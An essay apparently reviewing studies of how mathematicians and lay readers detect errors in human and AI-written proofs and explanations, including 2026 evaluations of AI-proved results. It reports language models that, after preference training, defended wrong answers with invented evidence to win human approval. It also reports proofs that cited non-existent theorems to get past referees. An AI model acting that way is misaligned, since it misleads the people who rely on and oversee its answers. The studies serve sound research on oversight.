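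In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked a larger group of 109 mathematicians to judge a purported proof in undergraduate calculus, and again found substantial disagreement. Most of those who had called it valid kept to their judgment after hearing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. If they had merely overlooked the problem, more of them would probably have changed their minds. Applied mathematicians were also more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, which is consistent with the two fields having different standards.

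Stubbornness may explain part of this result, since people do not always give up a judgment when they should. Those who rejected the argument were also more confident than those who accepted it, which would make sense if some who accepted it had not noticed a problem. Still, different standards seem a better explanation for most of the disagreement.

The disagreement may also be confined to unusual arguments. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, and knew that many of their colleagues might not share their view. There was a strong consensus on typical proofs that used standard methods. Argument 2 is an exception because its method is standard, but it is awkwardly written and the mathematicians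 knew that it came from a student.

### The author's name

Selden and Selden also wrote that mathematicians seem to judge a proof independently of its author. However, six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Four said they would be quicker to assume a puzzling step was wrong if a student had written it. One explained that he would look harder for the sense in a colleague's proof, and would never finish grading if he gave every student the same benefit of the doubt.

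People can be wrong about how they read, so Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) ran an experiment to test whether knowing an argument's source changes how persuasive readers find it. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, they recruited 190 mathematicians and 194 undergraduates online and showed them three arguments. For each argument, they told a randomly chosen half of the readers its author or the textbook it came from. Readers then rated how persuaded they were from 0 to 100%.

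One argument, by the highly respected mathematician Timothy Gowers, gave informal reasons for believing a conjecture about the digits of π. His name raised ratings by about 8 points. Another was a picture-based argument by J. E. Littlewood, a leading mathematician of the last century. His name raised the mathematicians' ratings by 17 points but did not raise the students', perhaps because many students had learned that a picture is not a proof and gave the argument little credit, whoever had drawn it. Both groups rated the third argument, a formal proof from a textbook, at about 80%, whether or not they knew its source.

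A textbook may carry less authority than a famous mathematician, so Inglis and Mejia-Ramos ran a second experiment with 71 mathematicians and a harder formal proof by George Pólya, also famous. Naming Pólya made no difference to the ratings, while naming Gowers and Littlewood again raised them.

It is unclear exactly what these ratings measure. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2008), in *How persuaded are you?*, had already found at least five ways to interpret a request to rate an argument's persuasiveness. For example, one person may rate whether the argument is rigorous enough to publish, and another whether it makes the conclusion likely. A name might change which of these questions people answer. In a third experiment, the researchers therefore asked 214 mathematicians specifically how far the argument persuaded them that the claim was true. The names of Gowers and Littlewood still raised ratings.

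Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that an author's name matters only when readers still have doubts after reading the argument. They planted no errors in the arguments they used, so they did not test whether a name helps an error escape notice. If their explanation is right, a name would make little difference when readers don't suspect a flaw. It would matter more when a step troubles them slightly, because they may decide that a respected author must have had a good reason for it.

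A name can also affect whether anyone checks the proof at all. One of Weber's mathematicians said he skips the proofs in papers he reads for research if he is convinced that the results are true. In an unfamiliar field, he would probably just believe a published proof. Mathematicians know that published papers contain mistakes, as Greiffenhagen (2023) notes in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, even though anyone with the right training can in principle replicate a mathematical paper by reading it.

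## Experiments with machine-written answers that contain errors

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and readers can check those reasons. Many models also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that this reasoning may not describe how the model really reached its answer. But readers can still judge it as an argument, and experimenters can plant errors in it.

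### Omissions, contradictions and invented details

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in a model's reasoning about moral questions. They showed each of 800 online workers in the United States one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

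The researchers left some chains unchanged and planted one of three kinds of error in each of the others. In a hypothetical example, a chain describes a man taking a lunch box from an office fridge, the next sentence says the box has a colleague's name on it, and the conclusion is that he is doing wrong. For an omission, the researchers would delete the sentence about the name and edit the text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they might change a later sentence to call the box his own. For an invented detail, they might write that he is glancing over his shoulder, which the picture doesn't show.

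| Planted error | Readers who flagged an error | Sensitivity (d′) | Flagged when the verdict was the expected one | Flagged when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 51% | 78% |

The d′ column compares each detection rate with the 15.5% false alarm rate. Each participant judged only one chain, so d′ describes the group rather than individual readers.

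On this measure, readers were about half as sensitive to omissions as to the other errors. A contradiction or an invented detail conflicts with another sentence or with the picture, but an omission adds no text that could conflict with anything. The wording of the question may explain part of the gap, since someone who noticed a missing step might not call it "a factual or logical error". Park and colleagues also suggest that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state.

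The verdict also made a large difference. Park and colleagues took their scenarios from a collection in which annotators had labelled each behaviour acceptable or unacceptable, and participants flagged every kind of chain more often when the verdict contradicted the label. This looks like belief bias, but moral questions like these often have no clear right answer, and the labels record only the annotators' opinions. If a chain reaches an unpopular verdict, it probably contains a premise that many people would dispute, even if it skips no steps, doesn't contradict itself and invents nothing. Some of the 27% who flagged such a chain may have found that premise, in which case their flags were not false alarms.

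Counting only the chains with the expected verdict gives a d′ of about 1.25 for omissions, 1.88 for contradictions and 1.78 for invented details. These figures are rough because the 4% must represent very few people, but omissions are still the hardest to detect.

Participants who missed an error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 from those who read a chain with no planted error. Those who flagged an error gave it 1.99. The experiment can't show that people stop checking once they agree with a verdict, because finding an error would also make them agree less.

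Language models missed omissions as well. Park and colleagues put the same task to six models, which caught 30% to 68% of the omissions, 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the invented details. For omissions, the instructions mattered a great deal:

| Instructions to the model | Omissions caught | Sound chains wrongly flagged | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
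| Look for any of three errors, with definitions | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
| The same, and check for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

Defining the errors made the model much better at telling flawed chains from sound ones. The extra reminder about missing premises made it object more often but did not help it tell the two apart. The researchers did not test these instructions on people.

Omissions were also the most common error in unaltered chains. Park and colleagues collected explanations from the six models for 200 scenarios and used one of the models to classify the errors, with people checking a sample. They reported omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the chains, but in a smaller check of one of the six models, GPT-5.2, only 19% to 26% of chains contained any error. The higher figures may therefore be shares of the errors rather than of the chains. The ranking of errors seems more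 reliable than the percentages, and it suggests that readers will most often meet the error they are worst at finding, at least in this kind of reasoning.

### Confident and long answers

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the chains. Some used confident words such as "definitely" and "without doubt", some used hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", and the rest were neutral. Participants flagged an error in 40.5% of the confident chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hedged ones. Their reported trust in the system hardly changed, with averages of 2.70, 2.70 and 2.56, so a survey of trust would not have shown that a confident tone reduced objections.

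It is less clear that a confident tone made readers worse at finding errors. The three rates average about 46%, below the 58% average for flawed chains, so they seem to include the chains with no planted error. If so, a confident tone may have made readers less ready to object to any chain, sound or flawed. Park and colleagues report that the effect was strongest for omissions, which would fit a real loss of sensitivity, but separate false alarm rates for each tone would settle the question.

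Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the confidence and length of answers and measured sensitivity directly. Their 301 participants read answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o gave to multiple-choice or trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models made the errors themselves, which avoids the concern that planted errors may be unusually easy to find.

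The researchers scored participants by how often they rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%, equivalent to a d′ of only about 0.3. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 75% to 78%. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

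In a second set of experiments, each participant saw a mixture of answers. Some were only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Others added a short explanation, typically of 24 to 34 words, or a long one of 64 to 115 words. Short explanations raised participants' confidence in the answer, whether it was right or wrong, and long explanations raised it further. But participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and a statistical test gave moderate evidence that there was no real difference.

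These participants had little chance of checking what they read. On the multiple-choice questions, which covered subjects such as physics and history at up to professional level, they also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions, so being sceptical did not help people who didn't know the subject. An expert might use the extra words in a long explanation to find a mistake, so the result may apply mainly to readers outside their own field.

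Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, but this overestimate is harder to interpret. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only about half right. People who expected ordinary questions would have guessed too high. The comparison between long and short explanations doesn't have this problem, because the researchers rotated the explanations across the same questions.

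Readers judged answers that began "I am not sure" less likely to be correct than those that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A confident tone can therefore be useful if it goes with being right, but in most chatbot answers readers have no way of knowing whether it does. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), an experiment with 1,364 people, found that seeing a model's answer together with its stated confidence substantially raised people's confidence in their own answers.

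Layout can also affect readers' judgments. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared six layouts for a model's reasoning. Readers wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of correct chains when the model reasoned step by step, but in 20.8% when it split the problem into smaller ones and solved each in turn. Yet in a survey afterwards, readers most often chose the second layout as the best for judging the reasoning critically and locating errors. Reporting more errors, both real and false, may have made them feel more critical.

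### Reasons for a wrong answer

An experimenter can also ask a model to argue for a false conclusion, rather than planting an error in a sound explanation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) did this with news headlines in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Each of 589 people rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change their rating. About half the feedback was wrong. Some participants saw only a label marking the headline as true or false, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

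An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports the size of the effects. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Most of the influence therefore came from the label, but the explanations added substantially to it.

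Danry and colleagues also report that wrong explanations changed people's ratings more than correct ones did, though they had not planned this comparison. Wrong explanations could have a larger effect without being more convincing. People can often tell true headlines from false ones before they get any help, so correct explanations tend to confirm their first rating, while wrong ones give them more to change.

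Some of the wrong explanations in the experiment also had faulty logic, meaning they would not have supported the label even if they had been true. One explanation supported a headline about the broadcaster Newsmax planning to expand by noting that it backed Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Neither fact shows that it planned to expand. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the logic of a wrong explanation was faulty. For true headlines that the system called false, faulty logic made no reliable difference.

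This is encouraging because it suggests that readers notice some missing warrants. But the experiment used only 28 headlines, each with one wrong explanation, so the headlines with valid explanations may have differed in other ways from those with invalid ones. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people. Those who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a wrong explanation.

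The earlier version also covered trivia, while the published version reports only the headlines. One trivia example shows how easily a plausible error can escape notice. It treats the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true, and lists as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange, which is the actual color of flight recorders.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion about wrong explanations. According to its subtitle, models help people "except when they are convincingly wrong". People who had a model's explanation, or passages retrieved from a reference source, were on average more than 60% confident even in their wrong judgments. Without such help, people had little confidence in any of their judgments, which was reasonable because they were mostly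 guessing. The retrieved passages made people more confident than the model's explanations did.

More recent work suggests that explanations increase agreement with wrong answers in some tasks but help readers reject them in others. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* asked people to judge answers they could not check. Reasoning chains, and explanations that the model wrote after answering, made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people judge a model's answers to questions from the LSAT, the reasoning test for applicants to American law schools. When the model was wrong, people who saw its explanation reached the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answer. They also agreed with it more often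 when it was right (89.2% against 62.5%).

The two results are compatible if explanations help only when readers can check them. An LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. To check an explanation of a headline, a reader has to look elsewhere. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites a similar argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely improve people's decisions because they seldom help people verify the answer. Even on the LSAT questions, people failed to recover from more than half of the model's errors.

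### Training on approval

If readers approve of some wrong answers, training a model on their approval could make it produce more such answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing answers from small 2023 models before and after preference training.

In the reading task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it. Each reading model was trained on scores from one of two reward models. The "general" one imitated people's preferences between chatbot answers, and the "task" one imitated people's judgments of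 arguments about passages like these.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Readers' judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that readers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

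Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely rose. The last column covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the results there.

Readers became more willing to accept answers, but they also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the general reward, about half the model's answers were right both before and after training. Together with the figures in the table, this suggests that readers' d′ fell from roughly 0.5 to 0.1, which is close to guessing. This is only an estimate, because the table's last column comes from a subset of the questions. With the task reward, readers were wrong more than half the time, though the scoring counted "not sure" as rejecting the model's answer, which may have added some errors.

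The readers' comments help explain why. Before training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were often easy to spot because they switched between answers or offered irrelevant evidence. After training, the models defended one answer throughout and made up more believable evidence. Their wrong programs became harder to read and passed the simple tests people wrote for them. One program passed all four of a student's tests but only about 27% of the full set. Wen and colleagues also say that people approve of flawed answers when they are wordy, citing an earlier study in which Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers from the website Stack Overflow.

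The reading task allowed only three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. At an ordinary reading speed, that is enough time for perhaps a fifth of a passage. Readers used all their time both before and after training, so they weren't being lazy, but they had to judge the argument largely on its own merits and search the passage for support. The result applies to hurried readers, who may well be common, and much less to someone who has read the whole passage.

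In the programming task, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so instead of training directly on human approval, they rewarded a program for passing its two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study also relied on a few simple tests, and it matched human judgments almost as well as those judgments matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). Still, a model trained to pass simple tests unsurprisingly produced programs that passed the students' simple tests, so this part of the study is better evidence about weak tests than about a preference for good style.

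The reading results have a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that, in about 87% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognise it, which left little to reward except how convincing an argument sounded.

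Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original study had found no improvement. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the full passage therefore mattered a great deal, but even without it, the newer model did not show the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not ask people to judge the new answers, so they did not test whether readers would still accept more of the wrong ones.

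In a reply published with the re-analysis, the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic. They argued that people who rate answers often have no time to check a long source, and that many companies also shorten texts during training to save computing power. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a study of poor supervision. It doesn't support the paper's broader claim that the effect emerges from standard practice, because the paper did not mention the missing passages.

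The human results are still evidence about readers, who accepted more of the wrong answers when the arguments were more consistent and the evidence looked better. But the re-analysis undermines the inference that ordinary preference training will usually produce such arguments. An additional experiment by Wen and colleagues also weakens that inference. When they rewarded the models for being correct rather than for seeming correct, accuracy improved and the models misled people much less.

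### From old models to new ones

These experiments don't show how often current models make mistakes. In several, the researchers more or less chose the error rate by planting errors, asking for wrong explanations or selecting difficult questions. Wen and colleagues used models that were small even at the time, and a newer model may get nearly all the same questions right.

The experiments do provide evidence about what readers do with an error once it is in front of them. How often readers end up misled depends on both things:

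share of answers that mislead = share that are wrong × share of wrong answers that readers accept

If an old model is wrong 40% of the time and readers accept half of its wrong answers, it misleads them with 20% of its answers. A new model that is wrong only 4% of the time misleads them with 3.2% of its answers if they accept 80% of the wrong ones. The new model misleads readers much less often, even though they catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

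Readers' detection rates may not carry over exactly either, because newer models may make different mistakes and people who have used chatbots for years may read their answers differently. The finding that omissions are harder to notice than contradictions is more likely to last, because an omission leaves nothing in the text to notice, whichever model wrote it. Older experiments on human-written text also found this. But none of the experiments that planted errors or used a model's own mistakes gave readers comparable human-written answers with the same flaws, so they can't show that machine authorship itself makes errors harder to find.

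Errors become rarer as models improve, and the work by Bottoms and colleagues suggests that this could make the remaining ones harder to catch. Participants in these experiments saw wrong answers often, and most were asked directly whether something was right. Outside an experiment, someone who has received 50 good answers in a row has less reason to check the next one and isn't asked to.

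## What experts find when they check machine-written proofs

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists several major mathematical results that AI systems proved in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and nine mathematicians verified and explained its argument. In November, L. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. That proof consists of a short explanatory note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

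Many machine-written proofs have no computer-checked version, though, and some are wrong, so a mathematician who receives one has to work out whether it is sound. These proofs are more realistic than the texts in most experiments on hidden flaws because their errors were not planted. But nobody has a full list of those errors to compare with what the readers found, so an error that every expert overlooks counts as a sound step.

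### Three batches of problems

In the First Proof project, research mathematicians test AI systems on problems that the mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first ten problems in *First Proof* in February 2026. The organisers also tried the problems on public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review.

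OpenAI tried the problems with a model it had not released. As experts read the attempts, the company's count of probable successes rose from five to six, then fell back to about five when one attempt no longer looked right. These numbers are rough. OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that people picked the best of a few attempts for some problems, and the organisers did not grade this batch.

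For the second batch, in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran the systems themselves and arranged formal refereeing. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call public models many times to work on a problem. The four systems produced 39 solutions, because a technical fault cost one harness, ProofCouncil, its answer to the sixth problem. Thirty experts refereed them at Harvard. Two or three experts read each solution, which carried the name of an animal to hide which system had written it. The editors then gave each solution a single verdict:

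| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

The 17 solutions in the first two columns passed and together solved seven of the ten problems. When a solution contained an error or gap, referees asked for major revisions if they would need to see the correction before trusting it, and minor revisions if not. A correct and comprehensible solution could not fall below minor revisions, however badly written, so the grades measure substance much more than form. Momus's developers reported faults that corrupted parts of its run, so its nine rejections are weak evidence about its underlying model.

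In October another thirty reviewers graded five systems on ten new problems. First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the results, counting a solution as correct if it scored at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got nine right. Astra alone got seven, a harness called MerLean got four, and Anthropic's Siege got three. Humanize, which used a model anyone can download, got none.

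Siege declined to answer five of the problems and got three of the other five right (60%). Astra answered every problem and got 70% right. With so few problems the difference means little, but these results give no sign that a system's willingness to answer makes its answer safer to trust.

As the success rate rises, a reader who accepts every proof also comes to be right more often than one who rejects every proof. In February, eight in ten proofs from the public models were wrong, while in October, nine in ten from ProofCouncil were correct.

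### Where the flaws were

Some of the rejected solutions in the second batch could not have misled anyone for long. Five of the 19 came with an admission that they were incomplete, though one of the five continued as if it were finished. Two others were attempts to prove the opposite of the right answer, which a referee who knows the answer can dismiss immediately.

Abouzaid and colleagues report that referees repeatedly found the systems working through routine parts in meticulous detail and passing quickly over the most difficult steps. The systems sometimes attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" and sometimes to papers that did not contain it. Judging by the editors' summaries, seven of the 19 rejected solutions relied on a source that did not support an essential step.

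One of the seven was ChatGPT's solution to the fourth problem, which Larry Guth had contributed. ChatGPT invented a theorem, attributed it by number to one of Guth's own papers, and deduced the answer from it in a few easy steps. The invented theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT had been asked to prove. All three referees noticed, but a reader who checked only the logic would have found no error, because the deduction was valid.

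ChatGPT's solution to the fifth problem had a subtler flaw. The problem is to determine whether a heat equation with random disturbances can have more than one invariant measure, which is a set of probabilities for the possible states that stays the same as time passes. ChatGPT correctly showed that one exists. To show that there is no other, it needed a property to hold everywhere, but it cited a result that guarantees the property only *almost* everywhere, meaning outside some set of states that has probability zero.

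A simple example shows why "almost" matters. A person wanders around a building with two rooms and no door between them. In one long-run pattern the person is always in the left room, so the right room has probability zero. A property that holds almost everywhere under this pattern can still fail throughout the right room, which is where a second pattern would be. The proof was meant to rule out a second pattern, and the weaker result can't do that.

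The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find this error. Like the false line in Weber's decoy about prime numbers, it closely resembled a true statement. ChatGPT had identified the right property as the "key point" before citing the wrong version of the result. ProofCouncil, by contrast, solved the same problem with a new approach, and all three referees called its proof essentially flawless.

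In most of these failures, the system stated the step but supported it only with a source or a word like "standard", which the reader had to trust or look up. Calling a result standard doesn't reliably signal an error, though. ProofCouncil's solution to the ninth problem also described some results from recent papers as standard, but those results were correct and the solution passed. Only a reader who knew the literature or searched it could tell this case from the others.

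Checking a sample of steps is a poor way to catch this pattern because nearly all the steps in such a proof are sound. The detailed treatment of easy steps also takes up the reader's time and may build their trust. Finding the hardest step first and reading it most carefully would work better, but the reader has to know the field well enough to recognise that step.

Referees sometimes disagreed, mainly about how much a flaw mattered. ProofCouncil's solution to the eighth problem presented its central claim as a known fact, but one of the two papers cited for it covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees spent a lot of time trying to prove the claim themselves, and came to think it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether this called for major revisions or rejection, and the editors rejected the solution. All three referees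 of ChatGPT's solution to the tenth problem asked for major revisions, but one considered it on the border of rejection.

ProofCouncil's solution to the first problem was a milder case. Halfway through, it gave an overview of its strategy that one referee called misleading at best and possibly false. Nothing in the proof depended on the overview, so that referee still rated the solution essentially flawless, while the other asked for minor revisions. These disputes fit the earlier evidence that mathematicians who disagree about a proof often see the same gap but apply different standards. However, the referees could ask each other for clarification, so their opinions were not fully independent.

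### The smell of a proof

Mathematicians usually form an impression of a proof before they check its steps. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, call this impression its "smell". A proof smells good partly when it gives a sense of why the result is true and shows which parts are crucial and which are routine. A good smell is useful evidence that a proof is correct. One misplaced sign can invalidate a long calculation, but if the strategy is clear and resembles others that have worked, someone can probably repair the slip.

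Klowden and Tao think the smell test has served mathematicians reasonably well. People with good intuition tend to write largely correct proofs, while others tend to leave enough surface signs to make a reader suspicious. As proofs have grown longer, sometimes to more than a hundred pages, referees have come to rely on this test more than they should.

The smell of a proof is a less reliable sign of its soundness when a machine wrote it, because a good smell, like polish, is then easy to produce. Klowden and Tao point out that developers design models to produce text that looks as much as possible like a correct human proof. The result can appear flawless and still contain a mistake that a human mathematician would have learned to avoid early on, such as asserting that all odd numbers are prime.

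They argue this from experience, not from an experiment, and First Proof supports it only in part. In the second batch, the quality of the writing did not always match the correctness of the proof. The referees found ChatGPT's solution to the eighth problem generally lucid and readable, but it lacked the most crucial step. One referee called ChatGPT's solution to the sixth problem "not well written", yet every detail appeared correct. Another thought UCLA's solution to the seventh problem was the least like a mathematician's work, but it was also correct.

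The third batch suggests that correct proofs are now often poorly presented. ProofCouncil got nine problems out of ten right, but reviewers gave a third of its solutions a negative average score for exposition. Astra got seven right, but reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions, so at least three of the correct ones had inadequate citations. A reader who judged proofs by their presentation might now reject sound ones as well as accept bad ones.

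On the other hand, a proof that dwells on trivial details and hurries past the difficulty does smell bad by Klowden and Tao's description, because it hides the hard part of the argument. Experts may be able to learn to recognize this new smell. The error about "almost everywhere" is a harder case, since ChatGPT had correctly identified the difficulty. The published verdicts came after the referees had read the proofs closely, so they don't show the referees' first impressions or how often those would have been wrong.

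### Euclid's propositions, proved again

Elementary mistakes seem to have become rarer since Klowden and Tao wrote in March 2026. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked three models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, citing only the definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions in each proof. Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest of the three, proved the whole book three times and made 26 confirmed errors in 1,395 proofs, or about 2%. The researchers' checks flagged no errors in the proofs by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

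An AI judge checked the proofs first, with instructions to presume a proof valid unless it had one of a few listed defects. Two human experts then reviewed all the Opus proofs it had flagged and a sample of those that took a different route from Euclid's. The judge may have missed errors in other proofs, so the zero for the newer models is less certain than the 26 for Opus.

The errors looked more like accidents than fixed misunderstandings. Opus got no proposition wrong in all three runs and only four wrong in two of the three, and it produced a correct proof in every case when it tried again. The errors were concentrated in difficult propositions. Euclid's own proofs of the propositions Opus got wrong averaged 755 words in English translation, compared with 153 words for those where Opus's proof cited exactly what Euclid's did.

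Even the correct machine proofs were unlike Euclid's. Li and colleagues measured the overlap between two proofs' citations by dividing the number of sources both cited by the number either cited. Two Opus proofs of the same proposition scored 0.68 on average, while an Opus proof and Euclid's scored 0.37. About 40% of the citations in the Opus proofs were to definitions and other foundations, compared with 13% in Euclid's. The machine proofs were also longer, averaging 375 to 702 words depending on the model, while Euclid's averaged 314. Telling Astra to prefer well-developed earlier results made almost no difference.

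In the most extreme example, Euclid proved a proposition about ratios by contradiction, using three theorems he had already proved. The machine verified the result directly from the definition of proportion, and the two proofs had no citations in common. Li and colleagues call the machine's style "building from the ground up".

The comparison with Euclid did not test whether the models' style makes errors harder for people to find, and the effect could go either way. Euclid's proofs cite about four things each, the Opus proofs about eight, and those by Fable and Astra more than ten, so a reader has more links to check. But many of the extra citations spell out justifications that Euclid leaves unstated, which should make each link easier to judge. The style matches half of the pattern in First Proof, the careful treatment of routine steps. The other half could hardly appear here, because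 the models had a fixed list of things to cite and no literature to misquote.

### Two checks of OpenAI's proofs

OpenAI has released many proofs, and two reports on their reliability seem at first to conflict. On 1 August 2026 the company published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean certificates. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) found no confirmed substantive error in any of the main results that had survived further scrutiny. In November, Liu reported nontrivial mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints.

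Liu examined different papers than Sienicki and Sienicki did. Sienicki and Sienicki used reviews collected by 27 August, while Liu's eleven preprints come from a much larger release on 6 October. Those preprints cover subjects such as the Kakeya problem in four dimensions, which is about the size of sets that contain a line segment in every direction.

The two reports also counted different things. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 existing reviews, without reconstructing the ten proofs, and asked whether any main result had a confirmed error. Liu counted any nontrivial mistake in the written argument, and the main conclusions of all eleven papers still held after revision. The version of a proof that people read can contain mistakes even when the theorem is true, and even when a computer has checked a proof of it.

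The audit's main finding is also less reassuring than it appears. Three of the ten results had only one review each. For another, a theorem about volume, neither reviewer found a confirmed error, but one wanted major revisions because several steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki class that result as incompletely verified. Lean certificates already made an error in the main results unlikely, so the audit provides little evidence of how likely its reviewers were to catch one.

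One objection turned out to be a false alarm. A reviewer said that a formula in a proof about quantum games had success and failure the wrong way round. The manuscript marks failure with a bar above a letter, and the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which may even have had a counterexample. It was withdrawn once someone looked at the typeset page.

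Later research has given some of the August results better support than another favourable review could. One result is that a problem about grids of points is hard to solve even approximately, and a mathematician named Song has since proved a stronger version. If the two theorems use the same definitions and assumptions, Song's implies OpenAI's, even if OpenAI's proof contains a mistake.

Liu's finding is better evidence about hidden flaws, because experts confirmed the mistakes and OpenAI's internal review had missed them. But an AI checker that Liu helped to build found them first, so the finding doesn't show how many of the mistakes a human referee would have caught without help. It also doesn't show that machines make more mistakes than people. Klowden and Tao say that minor and major errors are common in the human-written literature, and Liu doesn't report a similar check of eleven comparable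 papers by people.

The October release contained 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. Within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for mathematics at this level. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one proof.

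Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, whereas the checker found mistakes in all eleven papers Liu describes. Those eleven papers address central problems, so they are not a random sample and may be unusually long and difficult. But the difference suggests that a low number of early corrections is weak evidence that the remaining papers are free of mistakes, since most of them had probably received little close reading by then.

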